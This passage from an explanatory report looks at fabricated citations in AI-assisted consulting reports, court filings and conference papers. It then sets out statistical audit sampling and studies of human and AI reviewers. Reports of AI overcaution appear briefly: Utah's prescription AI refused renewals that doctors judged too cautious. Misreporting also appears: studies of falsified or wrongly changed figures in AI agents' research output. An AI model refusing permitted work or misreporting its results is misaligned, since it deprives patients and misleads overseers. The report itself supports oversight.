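| Too vague to trace | 12 | – | – | – |

Of the 33 sources that GPTZero could trace, 14 (42%) did not support the claim they were cited for. *OpenBioRQ*'s audit of biomedical agents found a rate of 15.9%, but it used a different standard. The accurate citations were no more reliable than the altered ones, though only five citations were accurate. Nearly all the traceable sources were real pages that a quick web search would find, so a reviewer who checked only that each source existed could have passed most of the list.

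Anyone who opened the cited pages could often see that they did not support the report's claims. KPMG cited a story about the Dutch telecoms company KPN as an example of AI agents, but the "agents" in the story were human staff. Its source for the claim that a Japanese railway used AI agents was a 2019 press release that did not mention AI. KPMG also wrote that the Austrian electricity company Verbund was using AI agents to manage energy. The closest source GPTZero could find was about Verbund's investment arm funding a Swedish start-up, and did not mention agents.

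GPTZero's judgements are debatable. It counted many paraphrased titles as hallucinations, although consulting reports often use abbreviated citations. It also marked one source as only partly supporting its claim on the grounds that a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor source, but a source's quality is a separate question from whether it supports the claim. GPTZero admits that some footnotes may have been meant to cover only part of a case study. The article ends by inviting readers to try GPTZero's own citation checker.

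The stronger evidence comes from the organisations in the case studies. UBS told the *Financial Times* that KPMG's description of its AI agents was "factually incorrect", as Business Today (2026) reports. Swiss Federal Railways called its case study "not accurate", Transport for London called its own "misleading", and NHS Greater Manchester also disputed what KPMG had written. In all four cases, GPTZero had judged that the cited source did not support the claim. The UBS source was one of the five with an accurate or nearly accurate citation.

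KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026 and began an internal investigation. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, a spokesperson said that the firm expects "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources" and that employees may have breached its AI policies. Like Deloitte, KPMG had a rule requiring review, but the rule doesn't show that anyone reviewed the report.

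GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the sources, but it says nine consecutive citations could be the work of a human editor or a better AI tool. Those nine have a different format from the rest and include four of the five citations that GPTZero rated accurate. Even if an editor did tidy them, only one of the five traceable sources among them fully supported its case study.

The report had been online for about eight months. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper had covered it, and GPTZero showed ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. Someone at UBS who knew the bank's AI systems could have spotted the false claim in seconds, but apparently nobody with that knowledge read the page and objected until the *Financial Times* asked.

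### PwC and the other firms

In July 2026, PwC faced similar accusations over four reports its Middle East business had published since 2024. eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* lists fake footnotes, unverifiable claims, and citations to unrelated or non-existent sources. GPTZero found the errors, and the *Financial Times* checked them before publication.

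The most striking claim, made in one report, was that governments in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia relied on a PwC product called Citizen Pulse. There was no evidence for this, according to The Decoder. PwC said that it took accuracy seriously and was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", but new citations would not help if those governments have never used the product. The reviewer could have checked this claim, too, without an outside source, since the people who sell Citizen Pulse presumably know who has bought it.

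AI may not be to blame for every such error. GPTZero's detector gave an 84% probability that AI had written that entire report, and the reports with the highest AI scores also had the most false sources. But four reports are too few to establish a pattern, and companies exaggerated their customer lists before language models existed. The Decoder leaves open whether AI is really the problem.

EY withdrew a study of loyalty schemes in May 2026 after GPTZero found apparently fake footnotes in it. By November, GPTZero had also accused Accenture of releasing publications that contained hallucinations. Governments have made the same mistake without using consultants. South Africa withdrew its national AI policy after at least six of the 67 academic citations turned out to be invented, The Next Web reports.

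### A court filing from the wrong draft

Lawyers have also submitted invented cases to courts, where the other side has a strong reason to look up every citation. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about such filings, but it can include only those where somebody noticed the problem.

Some of those filings may have had a competent reviewer. In a Florida case, *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, a lawyer said that he had found the invented authorities in a draft and removed them, but that the uncorrected draft went to the court. If so, his review caught all of those errors, and the failure came afterwards, in filing. The lawyer had an obvious interest in giving this explanation, although the mistake is easy to make when several versions of a document are in circulation.

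More careful reading would not have prevented it. The office needed to make sure that the file it submitted was the one the reviewer had approved, for example by locking the approved version or comparing the two files just before filing. Such a comparison would also help with late changes like Deloitte's citation formatting, because it would show that the references had changed.

### Why invented references dominate the published cases

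Nearly all these cases came to light because of references, which are the easiest part of AI-written work for an outsider to check. A journalist can ask a supposed author whether a book exists, and usually get a yes or no, without seeing any of the consultants' data. Errors in references are not necessarily the most common or most harmful errors in AI-written work.

Other errors lead to arguments. In its first enquiry, the *Australian Financial Review* also said that Deloitte had cited a real article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, in support of a recommendation that the article argued against. Deloitte corrected the title but called the supposed conflict "largely academic" and "misguided", and explained why its recommendation was compatible with Carney's view. Deciding who was right would take a reader who knew both the article and the welfare system, whereas checking whether the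 Crawford books existed took no such expertise.

Errors in analysis can be impossible for outsiders to find. In the Australian project, AI helped to analyse the code that decides when welfare recipients face penalties, which was probably the most consequential use of AI in the project. Deloitte says its staff reviewed this output too. The scandal was about the footnotes, but outsiders could not have repeated the code analysis without access to the code, so the lack of news coverage about that analysis does not show that it was sound.

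Omissions are even harder to catch. The invented study of rural nurses had a named author who could deny writing it, but if the Canadian plan had left out a relevant study, there would have been nobody to complain.

The number of other reports that were sound is also unknown. Australia's Department of Finance asked Deloitte what it had done to ensure that similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere", and wrote to every federal agency that had hired the firm in the previous year.

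GPTZero's list of cases is also an unreliable basis for estimating how many consulting reports contain invented sources. Its automated search looks for reports with suspicious citations, and an embarrassing result from a famous firm is good advertising for its software. The company has no commercial reason to publicise reports that pass. Its findings can still be accurate, and the organisations that KPMG described have confirmed some of them.

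### Invented references at an AI conference

GPTZero ran its software on more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the most prestigious AI conferences. Fortune (2026) reports that it found hundreds of invented citations in at least 53 papers, about 1.3% of those checked. Each of these papers had passed at least three reviewers.

The software may have missed some invented citations and wrongly flagged some real ones. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, argues that checking whether a paper exists is more reliable than judging whether AI wrote a text, and the company puts its accuracy at more than 99%, according to Fortune. Elsewhere, GPTZero says its tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations but has a higher rate of false alarms, because it flags anything it cannot find online. About half of the affected papers appeared to be largely or entirely AI-written.

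Even careful conference reviewers can miss bad references, because they mainly judge whether the research is new and sound, and few could look up every reference. NeurIPS receives tens of thousands of submissions. If 20,000 papers had 40 references each, and one person per paper spent a minute confirming that each reference exists, the checks would take more than 13,000 hours in total. Reading enough of each source to see whether it supports the claim would take almost 67,000 hours, at five minutes a reference. Conferences can use automatic checkers to confirm that references exist, but checking whether they support the claims still requires judgement.

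The reviewers may also have missed more serious problems. In the older trials with planted errors, journal reviewers reported fewer than a third of the major ones, which were faults in the research itself. GPTZero's check cannot distinguish a paper with a sound result and an incidental invented reference from one with perfect references and a worthless experiment.

The NeurIPS figures don't give a detection rate either, because they cover only accepted papers. Reviewers may have caught and rejected most of the submissions with invented references, or they may have caught almost none because they never looked. To find out, the organisers would have to run the same software on every submission, including the rejected ones, and compare the results with the reviews.

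## Sampling large batches and measuring the reviewers

Software could look up every reference in every NeurIPS submission, but most checks on a work product need a person. Suppose the battery maker now asks its agents for two-page profiles of 5,000 installers across Europe. Checking the sources in one profile takes half an hour, so checking them all would take 2,500 hours. The company can instead draw an *audit sample*, a subset that somebody checks in full to estimate the error rate of the whole batch.

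### How many documents to check

If a share p of the profiles contain an error, the chance that n randomly chosen profiles are all clean is

(1 − p)^n

With p at 1% and n at 300, this comes to 4.9%. A reviewer who checks 300 profiles and finds nothing wrong can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that less than about 1% of the batch is faulty. The *rule of three* is a shortcut for the same calculation. If n sampled documents contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n, with the same confidence. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (about 2.996), rounded up.

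The 300 checks would take 150 hours. Batch size hardly matters, since 300 profiles from a batch of 500,000 would support nearly the same claim. But the way the company picks the profiles can badly skew the result. The first 300 to arrive might all cover German firms with good websites, and a reviewer who chooses freely may favour short profiles, so software should draw the sample at random from the finished batch.

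Lijo applies the rule to the 0.85% threshold, below which checking was not worthwhile in his illustration. To show that an AI's error rate is that low, the company would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. If it found one faulty profile among 300, it could claim only that the error rate is below about 1.6%.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

A company deciding whether to use a batch should choose its acceptance rule before anyone looks at the sample. The simplest rule is to check 300 profiles and accept the batch if none is faulty. A more forgiving rule is to check 775 and accept the batch if no more than three are faulty. A rule's *operating curve* plots the chance of accepting a batch against the batch's true error rate. Here are some points on the two curves.

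| True share of faulty profiles | Accepted: 300 checked, no faults allowed | Accepted: 775 checked, three faults allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 46% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

Both plans reject 95% of batches with a 1% error rate. But the 300-document plan also rejects nearly half of the batches in which only one profile in 500 is faulty, and these may be usable. The extra 475 checks mostly prevent good batches from being rejected.

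A rejected batch needs rework or a full check. If the sample of 300 contains three faulty profiles, correcting only those three would leave about 47 others in the 4,700 unchecked profiles. Drawing new samples until one has no errors is no better, because a batch with 1% errors has a 22% chance of passing the 300-document plan at least once in five tries.

### Measuring the reviewers with planted errors

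The arithmetic so far assumes that the reviewer finds every error in the sampled profiles. If each faulty profile contains one error and the reviewer catches 60% of errors, a true error rate of 1% would show up as 0.6%, and the 1% claim would need 3/0.006, or 500, clean profiles. At the 41% detection rate of the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment, it would need about 730.

The same correction applies when the reviewer does find errors. If the reviewer flags 12 of 500 profiles as faulty, the observed rate is 2.4%, and dividing by 0.6 gives an estimated true rate of 4%. False alarms inflate this estimate. About 30% of the passages flagged by managers in Wiles and colleagues' study were not errors, and if the same were true of these 12 profiles, the estimate would fall to 2.8%. Someone should therefore confirm each error before the company divides by 0.6.

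The company can estimate the detection rate by planting errors in copies of some profiles, putting the copies in the reviewer's ordinary queue and counting how many errors the reviewer finds. Finding 30 of 50 gives 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. Supporting the 1% claim would then take about 415 to 650 clean profiles. Scores for individual reviewers are even less certain. With 20 planted errors each, the margin is about 21 percentage points either way, so a ranking would mostly reflect luck.

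Airports have the most experience with this method. *Threat image projection* inserts pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of some real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), many countries require it, and airports also use the results to identify officers who miss too many threats. In the United States, an officer whose monthly score falls below a set standard has to take remedial training.

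*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results until there are enough to analyse, and drawing the planted threats from a large collection that represents what screeners need to find. It also recommends accounting for each image's difficulty, since a screener who happens to get easy images will look better than one who doesn't.

Another problem is that some projected threats look artificial, which Riz à Porta and colleagues say could make the system less effective. In an office, a slightly different font would reveal that an error was planted and inflate the detection rate.

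Each planted error also tests only whether reviewers catch that kind of mistake. A reviewer who catches every pair of swapped digits may still miss most of the citations that don't support their claims, so the company needs a separate detection rate for each kind of error. It can test whether reviewers notice omissions by deleting a passage that the reader needs. Someone also has to keep the altered copies away from clients. One could easily be sent by mistake, just as the Florida lawyer said his office had filed the wrong draft.

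### Whether planted errors keep reviewers alert

People miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones, so planting extra targets might improve detection as well as measure it. A US airport security page, *Threat Image Projection*, says the system is used partly to keep officers "focused and attentive", but stating that aim isn't evidence that the system achieves it.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tests the idea directly in four experiments that scatter planted targets, called probes, through a search for rare targets. The paper refers to a benefit from the probes and tries to explain it. One experiment tests whether the benefit extends to targets that look different from the probes, another tracks eye movements, and another tests whether people need the feedback that comes with each probe. The paper treats better detection of real threats at airports as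 a possibility, since planted threats have mainly been used for training and monitoring.

The feedback may well matter. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, feedback after every image increased the effect of rarity, but airport screeners get a message when they find a planted threat, which reminds them that threats do occur.

A small number of planted targets may not be enough. Even after Evans and colleagues inserted mammograms into radiologists' workloads, cancers made up only about 1% of the cases, and the radiologists missed many of them. Planting errors in one report in ten might work better, but reviewers would then spend a lot of their time on known mistakes. None of this evidence comes from people reading AI-written documents.

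### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

A company can also estimate the number of escaped errors without planting any, by having two people review the same document separately. Suppose Ana finds 12 errors in the battery report and Ben finds 10, of which six are the same. Ben found half of Ana's 12 errors. If he also found half of all the errors in the report, there must be 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

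Together they found 16 different errors, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate assumes that Ben is no more likely to find an error if Ana has found it. In practice, obvious errors are easy for both of them and obscure ones are hard for both, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose the report contains 30 errors, including ten omissions that neither reviewer knows enough to notice. Ana and Ben could still produce the same counts from the other 20 errors. The formula would then estimate that four errors remain, when there are 14. Such shared blind spots may be common, since Panko's spreadsheet groups found fewer errors than independent reviewers should have.

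Dividing up the work causes the opposite problem, an estimate that is too high. If Ana concentrates on figures and Ben on citations, they might share only two errors, and the formula would give a total of 60. The estimate is also unstable when the counts are small, even if both reviewers check everything. An overlap of four would imply 12 remaining errors, while an overlap of eight would imply one. The method works best as a warning, because a small overlap between two people doing the same job means that many errors probably remain, but a large overlap doesn't show that the document is clean.

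### Sampling what lawyers set aside

Lawyers in large lawsuits have to find the relevant documents among what can be millions, and AI tools now do some of the sorting. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested one such tool on 1,600 documents from a client's earlier case. The tool found 89% of the documents that human reviewers had marked relevant, and the reviewers had marked 85% of its choices relevant. Its results were more mixed in identifying which legal issue a document concerned. These figures measure agreement with the human reviewers, who may have made mistakes.

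A legal team with a new case has no such answers to compare against, but it can sample the documents the tool discarded. Suppose the tool keeps 10,000 documents, of which 8,500 are relevant, and discards 100,000. If lawyers check 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 15 relevant ones, the discard pile probably contains about 1,000. The tool would then have found 8,500 of roughly 9,500 relevant documents, or 89%.

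Managers can apply the same idea to reports that have passed review. Rechecking only the reports a reviewer flagged will reveal false alarms, but it won't find the errors in reports the reviewer approved.

### Sampling claims instead of whole documents

Counting faulty documents works poorly for long reports, because most of them contain some mistake. The battery report has 55 claims and figures. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 42% of such reports would contain at least one error, and almost no batch would pass either of the plans above. The company would learn more by measuring the share of claims that are wrong.

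Suppose it has 200 of these reports, with 11,000 claims and figures between them. At five minutes each, source-checking a random 300 takes 25 hours, which is about as long as it takes to check five or six whole reports. The scattered claims tell the company more, because errors tend to cluster. An agent that misread one table may have used it throughout a report. When a reviewer checks m claims in each report, n claims give about as much information as

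n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ (rho) measures how strongly errors cluster within reports, from 0 for no clustering to 1 when a report's claims are all right or all wrong. With ρ at 0.1 and 55 claims from each report, 300 claims are worth only about 47. The same 300 claims spread over all 200 reports are worth nearly the full 300.

Claims also differ in how much depends on them. If each report contains one sales forecast, a random sample of 300 claims would include only five or six forecasts. The company could instead check 100 forecasts and 200 other claims. Suppose ten of the forecasts and four of the other claims are wrong. The error rates are 10% and 2%, but forecasts make up only 200 of the 11,000 claims, so the overall rate is

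(200 × 10% + 10,800 × 2%) / 11,000 = 2.1%

Dividing the 14 errors by 300 would give 4.7%, more than twice as high. With one forecast in ten wrong, the company would probably want to check the remaining 100 as well.

A reviewer who checks single claims sees each one out of context and is unlikely to notice a bad conclusion drawn from several correct facts. Some of the audit time should therefore go to reading whole reports.

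### Where the arithmetic fails

A single model can repeat a mistake across many documents. Suppose the agents used an outdated subsidy rate in 50 of the 5,000 installer profiles, or 1%. A reviewer who checks 500 profiles, with an independent 60% chance of catching each instance in them, would find none only about 5% of the time. But a reviewer who doesn't know that the rate has changed, and checks it against an old page, will miss every instance. If 40% of reviewers would not recognise the mistake, a sample checked by one reviewer has at least a 40% chance of looking clean, however large it is. Once somebody has found a repeated error, though, a text search can often find the rest.

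A sample also describes only the batch it came from. If the supplier updates the model without telling anyone, last month's clean sample is weak evidence about this month's profiles. Small regular samples are slow to reveal the change. If a reviewer checks 20 documents a week and the share of faulty ones jumps from 1% to 5%, the next sample has a 36% chance of containing no faulty documents. Even before the jump, 18% of weekly samples would have contained at least one, so a single bad document does little to show that the model has changed. If reviewers record the model version with every document, they can at least see when to restart the count.

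Any sample of practical size is too small to rule out very rare errors. To show that a dangerous mistake occurs in fewer than one document in 10,000, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 documents and find no such mistake, and that is six times as many documents as the installer batch contains. If a single mistake could kill somebody, reviewers need to check every place it could occur, such as every drug dose.

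Checking a sample of a document's claims can't reveal omissions, because a missing fact is not among the claims. To estimate how often omissions occur, a reviewer has to start from the source material and ask what the document should have included.

### A hospital's sample of AI-written notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit with several of these problems. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at UC Davis Health used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. They evaluated 356 of the drafts (4.7%). They recorded omissions, hallucinations, wrongly included details and bias, and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

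| Problem in the draft | Share of the 356 notes |
|---|---|
| Omission | 18% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% |
| Bias | 1.1% |
| At least one error with a risk of serious harm | 5.3% |

The serious errors included a wrong medication dose and a false statement that a patient had diabetes. If the 356 notes were a random sample, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained a serious error, with a plausible range of 260 to 620.

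The sample was not random. The doctors had volunteered to try the scribe, and the project team asked each to evaluate ten notes on each of two days. Most evaluated fewer than 20 despite reminders, and the median was 11. Notes by the same doctor also tend to resemble each other, so the true range is wider than the calculated one.

Each doctor evaluated their own notes, typically about four hours after the appointment. A detail that the scribe left out and the doctor had forgotten would not have counted as an omission. Nobody compared the notes with recordings or planted any errors, so the doctors' detection rate is unknown. If they caught 60% of the serious errors, the true error rate would be nearer 9% than 5%.

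The audit form took a median of only 38 seconds to fill in, though, which suggests that a hospital could run such an audit regularly. Taylor and colleagues want long-term monitoring because both the scribe's performance and the doctors' habits may drift. They suggest tracking how much doctors edit the notes. Of the 960 notes for which the supplier had individual data, doctors left 143 (15%) completely unchanged.

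Doctors found nothing wrong with 68% of the notes they evaluated, so the 15% share of unedited notes does not show that they were careless. If that share rose to 40%, the scribe might have improved, or doctors might have stopped reading closely. Planting a few errors in notes that never enter a patient's record could show which explanation is right.

### Relaxing review in stages in Utah

Utah uses sampling as the last stage of a process that begins with a doctor approving everything. The state has temporarily waived some of its rules so that companies can test AI systems that issue prescriptions, which are very short but have serious consequences. The table combines the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's signed *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the office's summary of its agreement with Legion, and ASCO AI in Oncology's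 *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), which covers Nolla Health.

| Pilot | Doctor approves before issue | Doctor reviews after issue | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals of common drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion, renewals of psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |
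| Nolla, new prescriptions for acne creams and gels | First 100 patients | 500 patients, daily | Weekly sample |

If the doctors catch every mistake, then by the rule of three, finding no errors among 100 patients would support an error rate below 3%. That limit would fall to 1.2% with 250 patients and 0.3% with 1,000. Nolla's shorter first stage may be reasonable because its system can choose only from approved skin treatments, while Doctronic's covers about 190 drugs, including blood thinners.

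Legion's agreement also sets pass marks. Doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. This is an accept-or-reject plan that allows up to four disagreements in the first stage. A system with a long-run disagreement rate of 3% has a 13% chance of passing that stage, and one with a rate of 1% has an 11% chance of failing it. Doctronic's agreement lists how often doctors agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no pass mark.

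Doctronic's early results show why the counting method matters. In the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other cases they asked for more information, and a second doctor reviewed the renewal. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raised the figure to 97%. But only the disputed renewals went to a second doctor, so the second review could only raise the figure. Sending some of the approved renewals to a second doctor as well would give a fairer figure. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

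The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those refusals too cautious. A Doctronic founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but the doctors' earlier results would no longer show how often the tuned system approves something it shouldn't.

Fierce Healthcare also reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in the second stage, but the signed agreement requires a review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients. Both may be correct, because the agreement allows the state to approve changes in writing. If reviewers checked only 10% of those 1,000 patients' cases and found no errors, the result would support an error rate below 3%, instead of the 0.3% that a full review would support.

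About three months into the Doctronic pilot, when a doctor still had to authorise every prescription, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Utah's medical licensing board nevertheless called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026. The campaign group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

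That criticism is correct for the individual patient. If doctors review 5% of renewals, about 95% of faulty ones will get no doctor's review unless the AI, the pharmacist or the patient asks for one. An audit sample mainly protects later patients, and only if a bad result leads to closer review. The state can end Doctronic's agreement at any time, but the agreement sets no disagreement rate at which doctors must go back to approving every renewal.

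## AI tools that help people check

An audit sample reduces the number of documents that get a full check, but a reviewer still spends half an hour on each installer profile in the sample. Software can shorten that time. Some tools help the reviewer find the evidence, for example by linking each claim to the passage it is based on. Others are AI reviewers, which read the document first and list what looks wrong.

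Lijo's model predicts that if reviewers find errors twice as quickly, half as many errors will escape. That is a reason to want tools that speed up checking, but the tools can make mistakes of their own, and they may change how carefully people check.

### Explanations and links

In several experiments, explanations made people accept more of an AI's wrong answers, the opposite of what researchers had hoped. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it, so an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier. In the paper's experiments, people solved mazes with an AI's suggestions. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to check without help and the explanation was easy to follow.

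For the battery report, a link that opens the regulator's table at the row showing 14,000 removes most of the reviewer's work, whereas a paragraph about how the agent analysed official statistics doesn't reduce it.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites later experiments that fit this account. In a 2025 experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, free-form explanations increased people's reliance on wrong answers, while sources they could check reduced it. In an earlier experiment, 206 law students took 30% less time to work through legal complaints when the relevant passages were highlighted, with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone, which leave readers to find the passage themselves if they doubt the summary, improved neither speed nor quality.

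Links help only people who open them, and several participants in *PaperTrail* were short of time.

A tool can also show reviewers where to look by listing the assumptions an agent made or marking uncertain claims. There is less evidence that this helps, although such aids showed some promise in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies and in *The Checking Problem*.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

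Software can look up every reference in a report within minutes and mark those it can't find. This check would have exposed the invented books in Deloitte's Australian report, but it would not have helped with most of the citations in KPMG's, which led to real pages about something else.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested research reports by 14 models and found that the links generally worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three qualities it measured. When the models searched more, accuracy fell but the links looked just as good.

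*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that the cited sources could not confirm 10–20% of the claims in AI-written investment reports. One report stated that the UK's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, and cited the government's page on the case, which gives the closing date as 3 November. A reviewer who clicked the link would have seen the right company, regulator and investigation, and might not have checked the date.

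Partial support is more common than no support. In *OpenBioRQ*, a GLM model judged that 37.4% of citations to real papers fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% did not support it. These rates depend on which model does the checking. When a Claude Opus model judged the same citations, it put the share that did not support the claim at 10.6%.

Software can confirm that a quoted passage really appears in the source, but somebody still has to judge what it means.

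An automatic checker also depends on its reference list. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked AI reviewers whether the internet standards cited in an answer were still in force. The AI reviewers caught nearly every outdated citation when they had a correct record of which standards had replaced which. The researchers then removed 24 of the replacements from the record.

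| AI reviewer | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The models did much worse with the incomplete record than with no record. They seem to have treated a missing entry as evidence that nothing had changed, even when the texts showed that something had. A company that gives its AI reviewer a year-old list of battery regulations can expect the same problem.

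### An assistant for reviewing court cases

The best test of whether an AI checking tool improves a person's review comes from debt collection. When someone is sued over a debt and does not respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, which grants the claim without a hearing. The court is supposed to check the paperwork first. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

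Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded. The researchers had selected 92 of the cases by randomly sampling requests without knowing the outcome. The court had granted all 92, including six with defects that should have led to rejection.

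The researchers then built an assistant on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it first picks out quotes and tables from the case files. Software confirms that they appear in the originals before the model writes a recommendation with links to the highlighted pages. This order makes invented quotations unlikely, though the model can still misread a real one.

Sixty-six law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned half the work to students with the assistant and half to students without it, then compared 204 case reviews from each group. The defect and false-alarm counts below are calculated from the rates in the paper.

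| | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, averaged over seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% |
| Defects found | 67 of 89 | – | 75 of 89 |
| False alarms on the five requirements with defects | about 128 | – | about 70 |
| Average time per requirement | 49 seconds | – | 37 seconds |

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. Their detection rate rose from about 75% to 84%, but most of the accuracy gain came from fewer false alarms. Students without the assistant rejected many valid filings, probably because they could not find the supporting page in time or did not recognise it.

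Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but on a few cases for each requirement they accepted a wrong recommendation where students working alone had decided correctly. The correct recommendations they accepted outweighed these errors.

By comparison, the students seem to have added little. Students using the assistant did about one percentage point better than the assistant alone, a difference that could be due to chance. On one requirement, whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, the assistant alone did slightly better than students using it.

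The largest gains came on requirements that meant searching many pages for one fact. Accuracy on the date of the last payment rose from 78% to 88%. A date is slow to find but quick to confirm, so help should work here according to Vasconcelos and colleagues' account. Tracing who had owned the debt takes more reasoning, and neither the accuracy gain nor the time saving on that task was statistically significant.

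Court staff might benefit more than the students did, because the staff have less time and the students worked from an explicit checklist. The staff might also grow used to the assistant over months and stop opening the links. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study in the court to find out.

The checklist also limits how far the result applies to ordinary reports, because the court knows in advance which seven requirements matter. The battery maker's assistant would find the missing fire rule only if somebody had told it to look for building regulations.

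### How accurate AI reviewers are

In an early comparison, AI reviewers looked about as good as specialists. In *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Gertz, Dratsch and colleagues (2024) planted errors in a set of 200 reports. GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors, senior radiologists found 89.3%, and less senior doctors found 80.0%. In *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026) still describe this result as matching human readers, but add that nearly all the evidence in the field comes from single hospitals and curated data.

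*RadCoT* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,170 real errors from a Beijing hospital's quality records. It compared a plain request to find errors with instructions that led the model through six checks, such as whether the conclusion matches the findings. With the six checks, GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.93. Across seven models, the average score for errors of interpretation rose from 0.57 to 0.75, which was still the lowest of the five categories. People had already caught all of these errors, so the scores don't measure how many errors an AI reviewer would find among those that people miss.

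The material an AI reviewer is given matters more than the wording of its instructions. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from an AI research project, falsified 25 to make the results look better, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the false ones. Its F1 score was 0.965 with the full trace of the project but only 0.268 with the report alone, well below the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging every claim. Without the sources, an AI reviewer can only read through the report, and it has the same trouble finding false claims that way as a person does.

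The researchers also gave eight people an hour to review an AI-written paper with 36 planted errors. Four had the paper and its code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the project's records and an AI reviewer they could question about them, and found an average of 3.5 each, about a tenth of the total. With four people per group, the size of the difference is very uncertain, and the records may have helped as much as the AI reviewer did.

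Several recent studies compare AI reviewers with people checking the same work. In *ReproBridge* (2026), two AI reviewers checked attempts to reproduce published results, looking for attempts that reached the right number in an invalid way. Measured against two human reviewers on 818 outcomes, Codex caught 79.5% of the invalid ones and Claude caught 61.5%. More than 85% of each AI's flags were correct. *RECLAIM* (2026), which graded 396 similar attempts, reports an F1 score of 0.82 between Claude Sonnet 5 and human graders. Only one person graded each attempt, so the study doesn't show whether two people would have agreed more closely.

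People make mistakes in these comparisons too. *PaperAnchor* (2026) sampled 300 numbers that AI agents had added or changed in draft papers, and two AI audits of the raw data agreed that 13 were wrong. A human checker passed six of the 13. In three of those six cases, the checker accepted notes in a results file as evidence instead of going back to the data.

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda et al., 2026) compared four versions of a Claude-based AI reviewer with student reviewers on 72 student projects from a statistics course at the University of Michigan. The instructor had checked the students' reviews. Each version of the AI reviewer raised only 32–36% of the issues that people had raised.

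The AI reviewers found plausible technical faults that people had missed. Some programs ran without an error message but calculated the wrong quantity, such as recoveries from a disease instead of new infections. In other projects, the data had loaded in reverse order.

People raised 271 issues that all four versions of the AI reviewer missed. More than half concerned what the statistics meant or whether the argument was coherent, such as a conclusion that contradicted the test it relied on. Another 22% concerned figures and presentation. Giving the AI reviewers checklists and course notes changed which technical faults they looked for, but did not noticeably increase the overlap between their issues and those people raised. The percentages are approximate because an AI matched the issues, and the researchers judged 75% of its matches clearly right and 7.4% wrong.

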